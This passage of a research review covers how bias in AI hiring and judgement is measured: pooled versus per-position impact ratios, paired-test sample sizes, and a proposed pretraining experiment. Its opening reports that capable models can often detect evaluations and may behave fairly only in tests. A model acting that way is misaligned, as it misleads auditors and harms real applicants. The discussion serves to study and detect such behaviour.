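*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models can often detect when they are being tested. If they behave differently in tests, the results don't show how they treat real users. This makes the weak form of the hypothesis especially hard to test, because it predicts fair behaviour whenever a prompt looks like a test for prejudice. If that form is right, a model that recognised every bias test would look fair in all of them, however it behaved elsewhere.

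Measuring how well a model recognises tests is also hard. Researchers show the model transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and ask which is which. In the *EvalDetectBench* experiments, 11% of the variation in the measurements came from which model had generated the ordinary transcripts, and this choice could change which models ranked highest. A prompt that worked well for one model could leave another doing no better than chance. An auditor therefore can't easily check whether a good result came from a model that had recognised the test.

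Karvonen and Marks's results would fit the explanation that models recognise when they are being tested, since the anti-bias instructions worked in bare prompts and failed once the prompts contained details of a real employer. But those details also made some models stricter and gave them more text to process, so the experiment can't show that recognising a test caused the difference.

### Judging without a correct answer

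When a judgement has no correct answer, researchers usually test whether the model treats matched cases equally. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this with a task that doesn't look like a bias test. They gave AI coding agents a spreadsheet of answers to mark, all written by one model but credited to different models. Every agent gave higher marks to answers credited to more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also marked answers credited to Claude Opus 3 above those credited to OpenAI's GPT-4o, while OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two datasets.

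The researchers then added an instruction to give fair ratings, which removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The bias concerned AI companies, so this is only indirect evidence about how models rate people, but it shows that the same guideline can work in one product and fail in another.

Equal treatment is a limited standard, because a model that shows no gap may have kept a preference out of its marks or may have had none to begin with. A single mark also can't reveal the bias, because a 7 out of 10 looks reasonable until someone sees that the same answer got an 8 under another name. Betley and colleagues suggest that this makes the bias hard to train away, since reinforcement learning normally scores one answer at a time.

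### Bias that disappears in the average

Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so studies of actual hiring compare how often each group succeeds. The largest such study of a hiring algorithm, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used records from pymetrics, whose software screened 3.4 million applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. The system was not a chatbot and did not read CVs. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to tell the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

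US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to identify possible discrimination. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. With all positions pooled, every group passed. When the researchers tested each position separately, many positions failed:

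| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The positions that failed were often popular, and received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If these applications had succeeded at the same rate as those from the most successful group, about 41,000 more would have gone forward.

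Stanford HAI's article *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial bias. Its example is a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tool recommends 70% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, and 50% of White applicants for both. If equal numbers of each group apply for each kind of job, both groups have an overall rate of 50%. But in finance, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6 (30% divided by 50%).

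An audit of a language model could miss occupational stereotypes in the same way. A model that favoured men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs by equal amounts would show no gender gap on average. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, but note that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers.

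Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms, so the figures in the table include a statistical correction. Without it, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 10.6%.

The result also suggests that fairness rules applied during training may not prevent disparities when a model is used. pymetrics says it works to remove bias from each of its models. In a study the company funded, outside researchers found that it had constrained all seven models they inspected during training to avoid adverse impact. Disparities still appeared among real applicants. The applicants for a position may have differed from the people whose data the company used to check its model, although the study doesn't test this.

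About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the researchers expect they missed some adverse impact. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say whether equally able people got different results. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The article for Stanford HAI goes further than the paper by saying the system "discriminated".

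A second pattern appears only when researchers follow the same person across several applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). The paper's own calculation, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also shows more repeated rejections than chance would produce. But in an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, the rate of repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. An audit that examines one decision at a time would miss this pattern, which could also matter for language models if many employers build on the same one.

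### How many cases does a test need?

Small gaps are easy to miss. Suppose a model recommends half of all applicants and a researcher wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points between men and women, using different CVs for each group. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Adapting the formula that Miller gives for comparing two models, the number of CVs needed in each group is

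n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the yes-or-no decisions in the two groups. For a rate of 50%, each variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so

n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

or about 8,720 CVs in all.

Testing with matched pairs requires a far smaller sample. In the unmatched test, most of the noise comes from differences between CVs, because stronger CVs are more likely to succeed whoever sent them. In matched pairs those differences cancel out, and V₁ + V₂ in the formula becomes d − gap², where d is the share of pairs whose two CVs get different decisions.

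In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a 3-point gap and changed its answer in 15% of pairs. By the formula, detecting that gap takes about 1,300 pairs, or 2,600 decisions instead of 8,720. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general, because they reduce noise without extra work. But testing for a gap of that size in each of 40 occupations separately would take about 52,000 pairs, which helps explain why researchers so often report averages.

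Repeating a test on the same material doesn't solve the problem. Popov's 152 repetitions give a precise answer for his four texts, but a conclusion about other texts still rests on a sample of four. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a gap that looks just significant is only one standard error from zero and could easily be chance.

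### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The most direct test would start with two corpora that are identical except for their balance. In one, 80% of sentences about engineers would refer to men, and in the other 50% would. Researchers would pretrain the same model on each, then give both models the same general post-training, with and without a fairness guideline. That makes four versions:

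| | No fairness guideline | Fairness guideline |
|---|---|---|
| **Lopsided corpus** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Balanced corpus** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four models would then rate matched applicants as a minor part of an ordinary office task, such as tidying a spreadsheet of applications, so that nothing suggested they were being tested for prejudice. They would also answer open questions about men and women in engineering. The researchers would state in advance which prompts they expected to trigger the guideline.

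Suppose each version repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman with the same CV. These invented figures show how often it picks the man, and what each result would mean:

| Lopsided corpus: without → with guideline | Balanced corpus: without → with guideline | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | The imbalance never reached the judgement |
| 80% → 80% | 50% → 50% | The data caused a bias and the guideline didn't correct it |
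| 80% → 50% | 50% → 50% | The guideline removed the bias |
| 80% → 50% | 50% → 20% | The guideline pushed both models the same way, and the data still matter |
| 80% → 20% | 50% → 20% | Later training replaced the data's lean with its own |

The weak form would be right if the second row described the office task and the third row described the open questions. If the second row described both, that would support the strong form, but only for the guideline tested, because another guideline might work.

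The reward formula predicts the fourth row for reward-based training, because the same push in log-odds (1.39 here) turns 80/20 into 50/50 and 50/50 into 20/80. The two models would still differ by as much as before in log-odds, and the guideline would produce an even split only for the model trained on the lopsided corpus. The experiment needs the balanced corpus too, because a researcher who tested only the lopsided one would wrongly conclude that the guideline had erased the influence of the data.

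Researchers would need to test each kind of guideline separately, since a system prompt might fail where preference training succeeds. They would also need several pretraining runs per corpus, because adding more CVs doesn't reduce chance differences between runs. At about 20,000 chip-hours per run for a small model, three runs on each of two corpora would take about 120,000 chip-hours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes some useful safeguards, including comparing a model with itself, where any "effect" must be noise, and deciding in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference.

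Three studies have used parts of this design, but none asked a model to rate a person. Tice and colleagues came closest, because they tested models with different pretraining data both with and without a system prompt asking for good behaviour. But they studied whether an AI acts against its developers' wishes, and their corpora differed in content as well as balance. Nadkarni and colleagues made a cleaner change to the data by swapping only the pronouns, but they tested no guideline. The experiment that swapped instruction data between OLMo and T5 crossed pretraining with later training, but it used existing models.
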